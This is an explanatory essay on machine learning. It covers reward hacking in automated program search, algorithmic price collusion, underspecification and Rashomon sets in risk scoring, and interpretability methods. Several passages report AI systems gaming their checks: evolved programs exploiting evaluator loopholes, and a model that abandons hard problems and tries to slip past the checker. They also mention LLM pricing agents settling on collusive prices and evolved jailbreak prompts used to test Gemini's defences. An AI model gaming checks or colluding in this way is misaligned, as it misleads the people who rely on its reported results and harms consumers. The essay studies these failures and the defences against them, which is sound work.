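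If only complete, correct solutions earn credit, the search may have nothing to follow, as in Thompson's failed experiments with a threshold. One mathematician wanted to find a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape. AlphaEvolve could not tell from the number of planes whether it was getting closer to a better answer. The team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, although the mathematician pointed out that cutting 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. They settled on a heavy penalty for missed edges. Partial credit like this makes the search possible, but the search may then raise its score without reaching the real goal.

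### Climbing noise

A search can also exploit luck. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These classifiers, called probes, are small networks that read the internal signals of Google's Gemini model as it processes a request. AlphaEvolve generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs, starting from a standard one.

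The standard design had a weighted test error of 3.53 per cent, and the best evolved design reached 2.53. The gain was useful but smaller than the researchers had expected from the improvement in the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising. They believe that a large early drop in the error came partly from randomness. A probe's training begins from random parameters, and some starting points happen to do better on a particular score, so the search kept lucky designs along with better ones. The researchers' handmade designs did about as well as the evolved one.

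Suppose that 2,500 designs all have a true error of 3 per cent, and that measurements of it vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 2,500 measurements will typically be about 3.5 standard deviations below the average. The search would therefore report an error of about 2 per cent for the winning design, even though all the designs are equally good. Training each design nine times and averaging the results would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 percentage points and raise the winner's apparent error to about 2.65 per cent.

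Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by training each design from several random starting points. This reduces the effect of luck in training, but it doesn't help when the validation examples happen to suit one design. They also recommend doing a small run, checking it on measures the search isn't optimising, and finding out why those measures lag behind before starting a larger run.

The researchers also encountered ordinary reward hacking. In a related project, they used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts that tried to get harmful answers out of Gemini, to test their defences. Some of the evolved prompts led to attacks so long that they crashed the servers, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the evaluator to count it as a failure.

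### Catching the programs that cheat

The simplest check is to confirm that an output is valid before scoring it. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model stores data about each piece of the text, and the program chooses which pieces to keep. One mutation removed the code that cut the list of pieces to the permitted length, so the program kept everything and got an artificially high accuracy score. The evaluator now checks the list's length and confirms that it has no duplicates and refers only to pieces that exist. It rejects any program that fails these checks, so a high score elsewhere can't offset the violation.

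This works well for a loophole that someone has thought of. For the AlphaEvolve study, the developers gave a language model a collection of known reward hacks. Before each new experiment ran, the model checked it for similar weaknesses. It was good at finding the common ones, but new hacks still appeared during the searches.

Another approach is to have a second AI agent read every candidate program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The reviewing agent flagged 7.8 per cent of the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in one set-up and 16.6 per cent in another. It flagged none of those written by a smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Without the reviewer, the larger model's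 search recorded scores above ten billion, while the best known answers are around 2.636.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks. This is plausible, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs in each set-up. The smaller model also served as the reviewer, so it may have missed some hacks. It is also unclear how much the review helped. The circles can't have a larger total area than the square, which limits the sum of their radii to about 2.88, so a score of ten billion is clearly false. When the researchers ran the larger model without a reviewer and discarded scores above 3, its best result was as good as the best result with a reviewer. A reviewer is more useful where no such limit exists, or where a false score looks believable.

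*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) deals with a harder case, in which a program can give all the right numbers and still be worthless. The paper collects 29 open problems, many of which involve finding a simple rule that explains a known pattern of counts. For example, there are five ways to go from the bottom left to the top right of a 3-by-3 grid, moving only up or right and never dropping below the diagonal. The rule must give one path the value 0, two the value 1, one the value 2 and one the value 3. A real solution is to count the whole squares between each path and the diagonal, which also works for larger grids. A program could cheat by assigning 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 to the paths in any order, which would match the pattern without explaining it.

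Their checker has five stages:

1. It rejects programs that use forbidden functions, such as those that read files.
2. It limits the length of the program, which makes it hard to store a list of answers.
3. It runs the program and compares the results with the known pattern.
4. It runs it again on the same objects in a different order, to catch programs that hand out values according to their place in the queue.
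5. It limits computing time and memory.

An AI judge then reads the programs that pass and decides whether they contain a meaningful rule. To test the judge, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra write 51 honest programs and 51 disguised cheats. The same model, acting as the judge, classified all 102 correctly. The problems were made up and fairly simple, and a model may spot its own cheats more easily than those of a stronger model. The researchers still require an expert to review any program that passes.

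On the open problems, GPT-6 Astra often cheated, and none of its proposals passed both the checker and the judge. OpenAI's internal models did much better, proposing solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of these genuine, but at least 4 of the 21 relied on some form of cheating. The agents worked on each problem in their own way, without an evolutionary search around them. Their instructions explained what counted as cheating, and GPT-6 Astra reliably recognised it when acting as a judge. In its written reasoning, it frequently gave up on a problem as too hard and then tried to get past the checker.

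GenProg returned an empty list because its scoring did not penalize one. A clearer description of the task would not have helped, since GenProg could not read one. GPT-6 Astra had such a description and cheated anyway, so better instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem for language models either.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

A search can also pursue exactly the objective its owner set and still produce a result that nobody requested. Suppose two competing shops each use a learning algorithm to set prices, and each algorithm's objective is its own shop's profit. Competition should push prices down, but both shops would earn more if both kept prices up. Human managers who agreed to do this would usually be breaking the law.

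Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated this situation with a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. The situation *s* is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. After charging a price *p*, the algorithm updates its estimate:

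new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old estimates, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts (0.95 in the main experiments). With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations, so each table has 3,375 entries. The algorithms start by choosing prices mostly at random and gradually shift to the price with the highest estimate. They can't communicate, and their code contains no reference to cooperation.

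Each unit cost 1 to supply. Fully competitive firms would have charged about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms settled on prices in between, and their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the single owner's. The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and over the next few periods both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. This pattern makes undercutting unprofitable, which is how economists expect a cartel to hold together. The effect weakened with more competitors, but profits were still 64 per cent of the way to the single owner's level with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

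The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change a day, 500,000 periods would take nearly 1,400 years, and even at one a minute, most of a year. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one, with few firms, a short list of prices and steady demand. Calvano and colleagues tried unequal costs and varying demand and still found high prices. They also pointed out that firms could train their algorithms in simulations before using them, although this helps only if the simulated rivals resemble the real ones.

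The objection that learning is slow applies less to language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had such models set prices in a similar simulated market. The models reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions, which a shop owner might consider harmless, substantially affected how high the prices went.

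Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated learning algorithms that trade in a financial market and found two ways they reached unusually high profits. In some conditions, the algorithms learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, they learned badly. They stopped trying aggressive trades after a few unlucky results, so they never discovered that these would have been profitable. A regulator who saw only the profits could not tell which had happened. The remedies might differ, since better learning would remove the second problem but perhaps not the first.

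Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both appeared to have adopted the software. This is consistent with the algorithms having learned to avoid competing, but the researchers could not inspect the software to check.

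## Why can systems with the same test score behave differently?

Two engineers can run the same outer algorithm on the same data, get the same score on a held-out test, and end up with decision rules that behave differently in use. This happens when many rules fit the data and the objective equally well, so chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, determine which rule each engineer gets.

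### When the data leave the rule undecided

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns to label photographs. If the birds in its training photos always appear in nature and the cars always appear in cities, the system can label them correctly using either the shape of the object or the background. Nothing in the photos shows which of the two the label refers to.

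Adding a second weight to the one-weight network from earlier can show how training determines which of the systems with the same score we get. The first input measures how bird-like the shape is, and the second measures how green the background is. The output is *w*₁ times the first input plus *w*₂ times the second, and an output of 1 means "bird". The only training example is a bird in a wood, with both inputs equal to 2 and a target of 1. Any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit it perfectly.

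Because the two inputs are equal, the slope is the same for both weights, so every correction changes both by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays exactly as it was at the start:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for a bird in a wood | Output for a bird in a street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.05 and 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 |

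All three networks would score perfectly on a held-out test of more birds in woods. A thousand more training photos of the same kind wouldn't reveal a difference between them either, but a single photo of a bird in a street would.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, in which using the wrong rule improves a model's performance on the data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis, so any model trained to do well on those pictures would tend to use them. When training is underspecified,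 training the same network again may produce a model with a different fault or no fault at all.

Even models with only two parameters can fit the same data equally well and make different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues fitted a standard epidemic model to the early weeks of a simulated outbreak. Its parameters are the rate at which an infected person infects others, *β*, and the number of days that person stays infectious, *D*. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, and only this rate can be estimated from the early data. A *β* of 0.5 with a *D* of 4 gives growth of 0.25 a day, and so does a *β* of 0.3 with a *D* of 20. Yet about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 53 per cent in the second. The researchers found that their forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting started.

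### The Rashomon set and ambiguity

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give believable but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Later researchers turned the idea into a definition. Let *H* be all the models of some kind, *L*(*h*) the error of a model *h* on a given set of data, and *h*\* the model with the lowest error. For a chosen margin *ε*, the Rashomon set is

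*R*(*ε*) = {*h* in *H* : *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + *ε*}

If the best model errs on 10 per cent of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on 11 per cent or fewer. A program can list the whole set for some simple kinds of model, but nobody can do this for neural networks, so researchers train many networks and keep those within the margin of the best one they found.

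The ambiguity of a set of models is the share of cases on which at least two of them disagree. Suppose two loan models each score 90 per cent, making the wrong decision on 10 of 100 applicants. Each decision is either yes or no, so the models disagree only when one is wrong and the other is right. They never disagree if they are wrong about the same ten people, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 20 applicants, and the bank's choice of model determines the result for a fifth of the applicants.

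Ambiguity also depends on how many models one compares. With ten such models, each wrong about a different ten people, any two still disagree on only 20 applicants. But for every applicant, one model disagrees with the other nine, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent. High ambiguity in a large collection of models may mean only that, in each case, a few models disagree with the rest.

### Identical training, different seeds

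D'Amour and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that such differences matter in practice. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. After confirming that the models did equally well on an ordinary held-out test, the researchers gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness.

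In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated images. Two copies typically gave different labels to 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs, but to 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

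The language experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained it from scratch five times, then trained each version 20 times on a further task, rating how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. For the stress test, the models compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The difference between the two ratings was correlated with the share of women in each profession in American employment statistics, at 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. The more accurate models were not noticeably more or less prone to this, so a developer could have had a less stereotyped model with almost no loss of accuracy, but could not have identified it from the usual test.

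These models are small by current standards, but the study also included 30 copies of a larger image network trained on far more data. Their scores varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with reduced contrast.

Teney and colleagues conclude that identifying the model that will do best under distribution shift requires information or assumptions beyond scores on familiar data. They also developed a method for exposing the problem before a system is in use. It trains several models at once and penalises them for responding to the same features of the input. If all the models still do well on the ordinary test, the data are compatible with more than one choice of features. A person must then choose among the models, using examples from the new setting or knowledge of the task.

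### Which accidents of training matter

A new seed usually changes several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the starting weights, the order in which the network processes the training examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying only that one, and 100 more with everything varying.

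On three datasets of numerical measurements, varying the starting weights produced the widest range of accuracy and, in general, the most disagreement among networks with close to the best accuracy. On two image datasets, the three sources had more similar effects, but the researchers also used a different type of network there, so either the network or the data could explain the difference.

How much the networks disagreed depended heavily on the task. An image counted as ambiguous if even one network, in a group of up to 100, classified it differently from the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the share of ambiguous images reached about 50 per cent, although each network was wrong on only about 14 per cent. On a set of clothing pictures, the share was usually below 20 per cent.

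The size of the Rashomon set was a poor guide to how much its models disagreed. On the numerical data, varying the order of the examples tended to produce large sets whose members mostly agreed, while varying the starting weights produced smaller sets whose members disagreed more. So even when many good models exist, people's results may not depend on which one an organisation installs.

### Prison risk scores that mostly agreed

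The most detailed evidence from a real decision system comes from RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. It estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending from 43 facts, such as age at first offence and level of education. Staff use the estimate in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They worked with officials to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a program that could label every case. Then they searched for alternatives to RisCanvi that add up whole-number points for the same 43 facts. They allowed only models in which a worse indicator never lowers the score, and looked for those with similar error rates across age, sex and nationality groups. Ten runs produced 78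 models, each with an error rate within one percentage point of that of the best model its run had started from.

To judge how much these models could have disagreed, Singh and Castillo derived a worst case. If *r* out of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the cases. Writing *μ* for the average number of models that are wrong about a case, and *δ* for the part of *μ* after the decimal point, they proved that

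average agreement between two models ≥ 1 − [*μ*(*K* − *μ*) − *δ*(1 − *δ*)] / [*K*(*K* − 1)/2]

For the two loan models, *K* is 2 and *μ* and *δ* are both 0.2, so the formula gives a minimum agreement of 80 per cent, which matches the 20 disputed applicants. The researchers' basic scoring models were right for 65 per cent of the people in the test. For 78 models with that accuracy, the minimum agreement is about 54 per cent.

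Two models drawn at random from the 78 agreed on 91 per cent of the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose records the researchers had kept for testing. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of them. The models gave very different points to each fact but mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold between the two predictions.

This is good evidence that having many models to choose from need not make decisions arbitrary. It is consistent with the results on random seeds, because the people in the test came from the same prison system as those in the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues found the largest differences on unfamiliar inputs. The restrictions on the models may also have reduced disagreement. Singh and Castillo point out that earlier studies, which selected models by accuracy alone, often found more disagreement, including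 on data about COMPAS, the American risk tool. They examined only the 78 models that their search found, and a complete Rashomon set could contain many more, so another acceptable model might still change a given prisoner's result.

### What to do when good models disagree

That left about 30 per cent of the people in the Catalan test with a result that depended on the choice of model. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), equally accurate models that strongly conflict over someone arguably cannot make a reliable prediction for that person, however good their overall accuracy. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) examines how measures of such conflict can also be used in audits. But an organisation that has to decide still needs a way to settle the disputed cases.

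Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, based on the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. A person is flagged as a likely reoffender only if every model flags them. The table compares the results on the 2019 releases, in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for people who reoffended and people who did not.

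| | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5.2 | 84.3 | 71.5 | 55.3 |
| One scoring model (average of ten) | 43.0 | 17.0 | 64.6 | 70.0 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 27.8 | 31.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 |

The policy wrongly flags many fewer people than a single scoring model does, but it misses nearly twice as many reoffenders. Its success may be partly due to the training data. The researchers had to leave out people released after 2014 who had not reoffended, because the legal definition allows five years for reoffending and that time had not yet passed. Reoffenders therefore made up about 55 per cent of the training records but only 29 per cent of the test records. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, and always taking the lowest score counteracts this.

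The table also shows that the models can all agree and still be wrong. The policy flags only people whom all 78 models flag, so all 78 wrongly flagged 27.8 per cent of those who did not reoffend. Choosing any one of these models, or combining their votes in any way, would still have flagged these people.

The most common alternative is to average the predictions of many models. This makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one model, but someone has to maintain all the models, and a prisoner or loan applicant can no longer trace the result to one readable set of points. They still can under the lowest-risk policy because each score comes from a single model, although different people's scores may come from different models.

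Another option is to choose a model at random for each case, so that the same people do not always bear one model's mistakes. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) tested this on four datasets, with 25 good models for each, and found accuracy about 1 to 4 per cent lower than with averaging. People affected by such decisions also tend to dislike random selection, according to research that Singh and Castillo cite. An applicant could understandably object to a refusal that a second draw might have reversed.

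Haghighat and colleagues prefer to correct the models until they agree. Their most effective method finds the two models that differ most and compares both with the actual outcomes in held-out cases. Suppose that for one group of borrowers, the first model predicts a 70 per cent chance of repayment and the second predicts 40 per cent. The average prediction of all the models is 55 per cent, and 45 per cent of the group repaid. The first model has the larger error, so the method moves its prediction towards both the repayment rate and the average, to 50 per cent if the two have equal weight. The method keeps the change if it reduces the error by enough, then moves on to other pairs.

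This method cut the rate of disagreement by 90 to nearly 100 per cent across the four datasets, while accuracy was between 0.7 per cent lower and 2.6 per cent higher than with averaging. It needs enough held-out cases with known outcomes to determine which model is wrong. It also does little about errors that all the models share, because it uses only cases where they differ. The researchers combined it with a second correction that compares each model with the outcomes of similar cases, but the combination lowered accuracy by more than 2 per cent on two of the datasets.

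Apicella and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of presenting disputed cases as uncertain instead of giving a single unqualified prediction. In Catalonia, this would have applied to about three in ten people. Staff would then have to spend time deciding these cases, and their judgement may be no more consistent than the models'.

### Could engineers know in advance which rule training will produce?

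None of these remedies explains why a particular training run ended with one rule rather than another. Stein and Raidl argue that this part of the opacity may never go away entirely. They treat training as a dynamical system, a process whose state changes according to fixed rules, as the weather does. The weights are the state, and gradient descent is the rule that updates them. They attribute the difficulty of understanding training to three properties.

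One reason is that training is sensitive to how it starts. In experiments that Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published in 2010, changing the range from which a program drew the starting weights altered the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In a later experiment by other researchers, a network learned its task with one spread of starting weights but failed to learn it at all with another.

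Training also involves feedback, since correcting one weight alters the later corrections to the others. Scientists usually can't solve systems with this kind of feedback using a formula, so they run experiments on networks and generalise from the results. These experiments carry the usual risks of biased design and findings that others can't reproduce.

Networks are also sensitive to their training data, including the order of the examples. In one study, a network learned to recognise simple shapes before more varied ones, and its final accuracy depended on when the switch took place. In another, changing a single training image by an amount too small for a person to see reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

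Stein and Raidl argue that these properties are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would produce a different kind of learning. They conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce opacity might be a "pipe dream" unless engineers build readable models from the start.

The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A process can be sensitive and still be well understood, as the logistic map is. Sensitivity makes the outcome of training unpredictable without a trial run, but showing that people could not understand the outcome afterwards requires a further argument.

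Stein and Raidl acknowledge that engineers are in a better position than weather forecasters, who never know the exact state of the atmosphere. Engineers can record every starting weight, example and correction, and can repeat the training run under the same conditions. But they have no way to anticipate the main features of the result without doing all the calculation.

In some cases researchers have found an explanation. Glorot and Bengio traced much of the trouble in their networks to neurons stuck on the flat parts of their activation functions, where the slope is close to zero and the weights hardly change. They used this finding to propose a better range for the starting weights, and rules of this kind are now standard. The researchers who altered the single training image had calculated which change would have the effect they wanted, so the sensitivity was predictable to that extent.

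Another gap in the evidence on starting weights is that it concerns the method for drawing them, not the particular numbers drawn. D'Amour and colleagues and Apicella and colleagues partly fill this gap with experiments that kept the method the same and changed only the draw. This often had little effect on the test score but changed individual predictions considerably, which supports Stein and Raidl's view that small accidents matter. The Catalan models, however, reached similar decisions with very different points, so people may be able to predict a system's decisions even where they can't predict its parameters. That evidence is indirect because the search for those models did not use gradient descent.

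Ecologists can't predict which rabbit a particular fox will catch, but they have equations that describe how the two populations rise and fall. Stein and Raidl suggest that researchers might similarly stop trying to predict individual weights and look for laws about larger features of training, such as how quickly a network learns or how often two trained models will agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines when models trained on separate samples of the same kind of data will give similar answers on most inputs.

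## Why is a trained network hard to read, and how much can now be read?

Stein and Raidl's argument explains why engineers can't foresee which network training will produce, but not why they can't read the network afterwards. After training, the weights are fixed, and the owner can look up any of them, repeat any calculation and record every neuron's activity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Researchers in this field try to work out what happens inside a network and test their conclusions by changing its internal activity.

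The most obvious obstacle is the number of weights. Someone who read one weight every second, day and night, would need nearly 32 years to get through a billion. They still wouldn't know much, because a weight in a network has no fixed effect. For example, a neuron might have two inputs that are each 0 or 1, a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1. Suppose its activation function is ReLU, a common one that leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so changing the first input from 0 to 1 affects the output only if the second is 1. In a network with many layers, most neurons take their inputs from other neurons like this one, so the effect of one weight can depend on thousands of others.

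A trained network would be much easier to read if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some do. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of text-processing networks in which researchers found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But a typical neuron in a modern language model responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Three concepts in two neurons

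Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A model can't give each concept its own neuron, so it stores each one as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. This arrangement is called superposition, and the concepts stored this way are called features.

For example, two neurons can represent three features if their outputs can be negative as well as positive. The two outputs are the coordinates of a point on a graph, and each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre. The arrows are 120 degrees apart, with coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are active, the network adds their arrows. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow, adds the two results and replaces a negative total with 0.

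| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readout for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is perfect when one feature is active. When two are active, each is read at half its strength, and when all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so a language model can store far more concepts than it has neurons and only occasionally confuse them.

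Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would see it respond to all three features and might conclude that it had no clear function. They would need to know the directions of the arrows, which aren't labeled in the network's weights. Even then, they couldn't tell from the neuron outputs alone which features were active. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.87 could mean that features 1 and 2 each have a strength of 1, or that features 1 and 2 each have a strength of 2 and feature 3 has a strength of 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel. To choose between these possibilities, the reader has to assume that few features are active at once.

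### Proofs that explanations are hard to find

Even someone who knew what every neuron stood for might be unable to find a short explanation of a decision in a reasonable time. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much computing it takes to answer a few basic questions about a decision. For a lender that uses yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the questions would be:

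- How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of facts that settles the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- Does a particular set of facts settle it?
- If some facts are missing, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval?

The first three are easy for a rule that adds up points. Suppose four facts are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, and an applicant who needs 6 points has all four. The largest fact alone isn't enough, but the two largest give 8 points, so they settle the decision. Removing the largest leaves 6 points, which still passes, and removing the two largest leaves 3, so two changes reverse the decision. Both answers can be found by starting with the largest fact and working down.

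This shortcut fails for a network, because the value of one fact depends on the others. With 40 facts there are about a trillion possible sets to consider. Barceló and colleagues proved how hard each question is for three kinds of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Points added up | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
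| Whether a given set settles it | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of ways to be approved | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the computing needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has a fast method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than these, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder still.

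The proofs work because a network can imitate any logical formula. The neuron described earlier calculates "and", while a neuron with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 calculates "not". Enough of these neurons can encode any logic puzzle in a network, so a method that quickly explained every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle. A few layers are enough for this. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. Under a further unproved assumption, and with limits on how precise the weights can be, finding the fewest changes is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6.

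*Hard to Explain*, a 2024 paper, finds that explaining a neural network's decisions is generally as hard when the explanations only have to cover realistic inputs as when they have to cover all inputs. This gives little support to the idea that the difficulty comes from combinations of facts that no real applicant would have.

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search for circuits are also hard in the worst case. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, presents automated searches with provable guarantees about the circuits they find.

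All of these proofs concern the worst case. They show that, if the standard assumptions are true, no fast method can work on every network. The networks that people actually train may be easier than those in the proofs, and an explanation with one unnecessary fact may be good enough. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for what makes particular models hard to interpret in practice, and they don't claim to have measured what people find readable. Their table gives a reason for caution in treating computational hardness as a measure of readability, since finding the smallest set of facts is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which many people consider readable.

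Practical methods look for a good circuit, not necessarily the smallest. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced a program that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output, much as Thompson did with the cells of his chip. The researchers tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which had to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Every attention head (a component that moves information between words) that the program picked out belonged to a circuit other researchers had already found by hand. A newer method, CircuitLasso, handles larger searches. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), the computing it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined in the model, so examining twice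 as many takes about four times the computing.

A search for an explanation may also find too many. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained tiny networks to calculate simple logical functions, then counted the circuits that reproduced each function perfectly and the ways to interpret each circuit. More than one explanation could fit the same network, much as different models in a Rashomon set can fit the same data. The counts are lower bounds, because there were so many possible circuits that the paper examined only the smaller ones.

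### Sparse autoencoders

To label features that a model stores in superposition, a person first has to find their directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first. It takes in the outputs of a group of neurons and calculates a strength for each of a much larger number of features. Most of these strengths are zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the original outputs.

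Write *x* for the list of neuron outputs, *x̂* for the rebuilt version and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the strengths of the features, which can't be negative. If every direction has length 1, the standard objective is to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, and the hyperparameter *λ* sets its size.

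The penalty supplies the assumption needed to work out the features from the two neurons. Suppose the neurons output 0.5 and 0.87, and *λ* is 0.1. Explaining this with features 1 and 2 at strength 1 gives no error and a penalty of 0.2. Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 for the three features also give no error, but their penalty is 0.5, so the simpler explanation does better on the objective. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.9 for features 1 and 2 do better still, with an error of only 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. So the penalty picks out the right features but also makes them look weaker than they are. A real autoencoder also has to calculate the strengths in one quick step, so it won't always find the best combination.

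Barez and colleagues trace the idea to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters. They must then work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Gradient descent learns the features, so the tool for reading a trained network is also produced by an outer algorithm. People still choose the number of features and the size of the sparsity penalty.

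### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes Anthropic's method for following the steps between a prompt and an answer. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other main layers, called MLP layers, process the information at each token. The method replaces the MLP layers with something easier to read.

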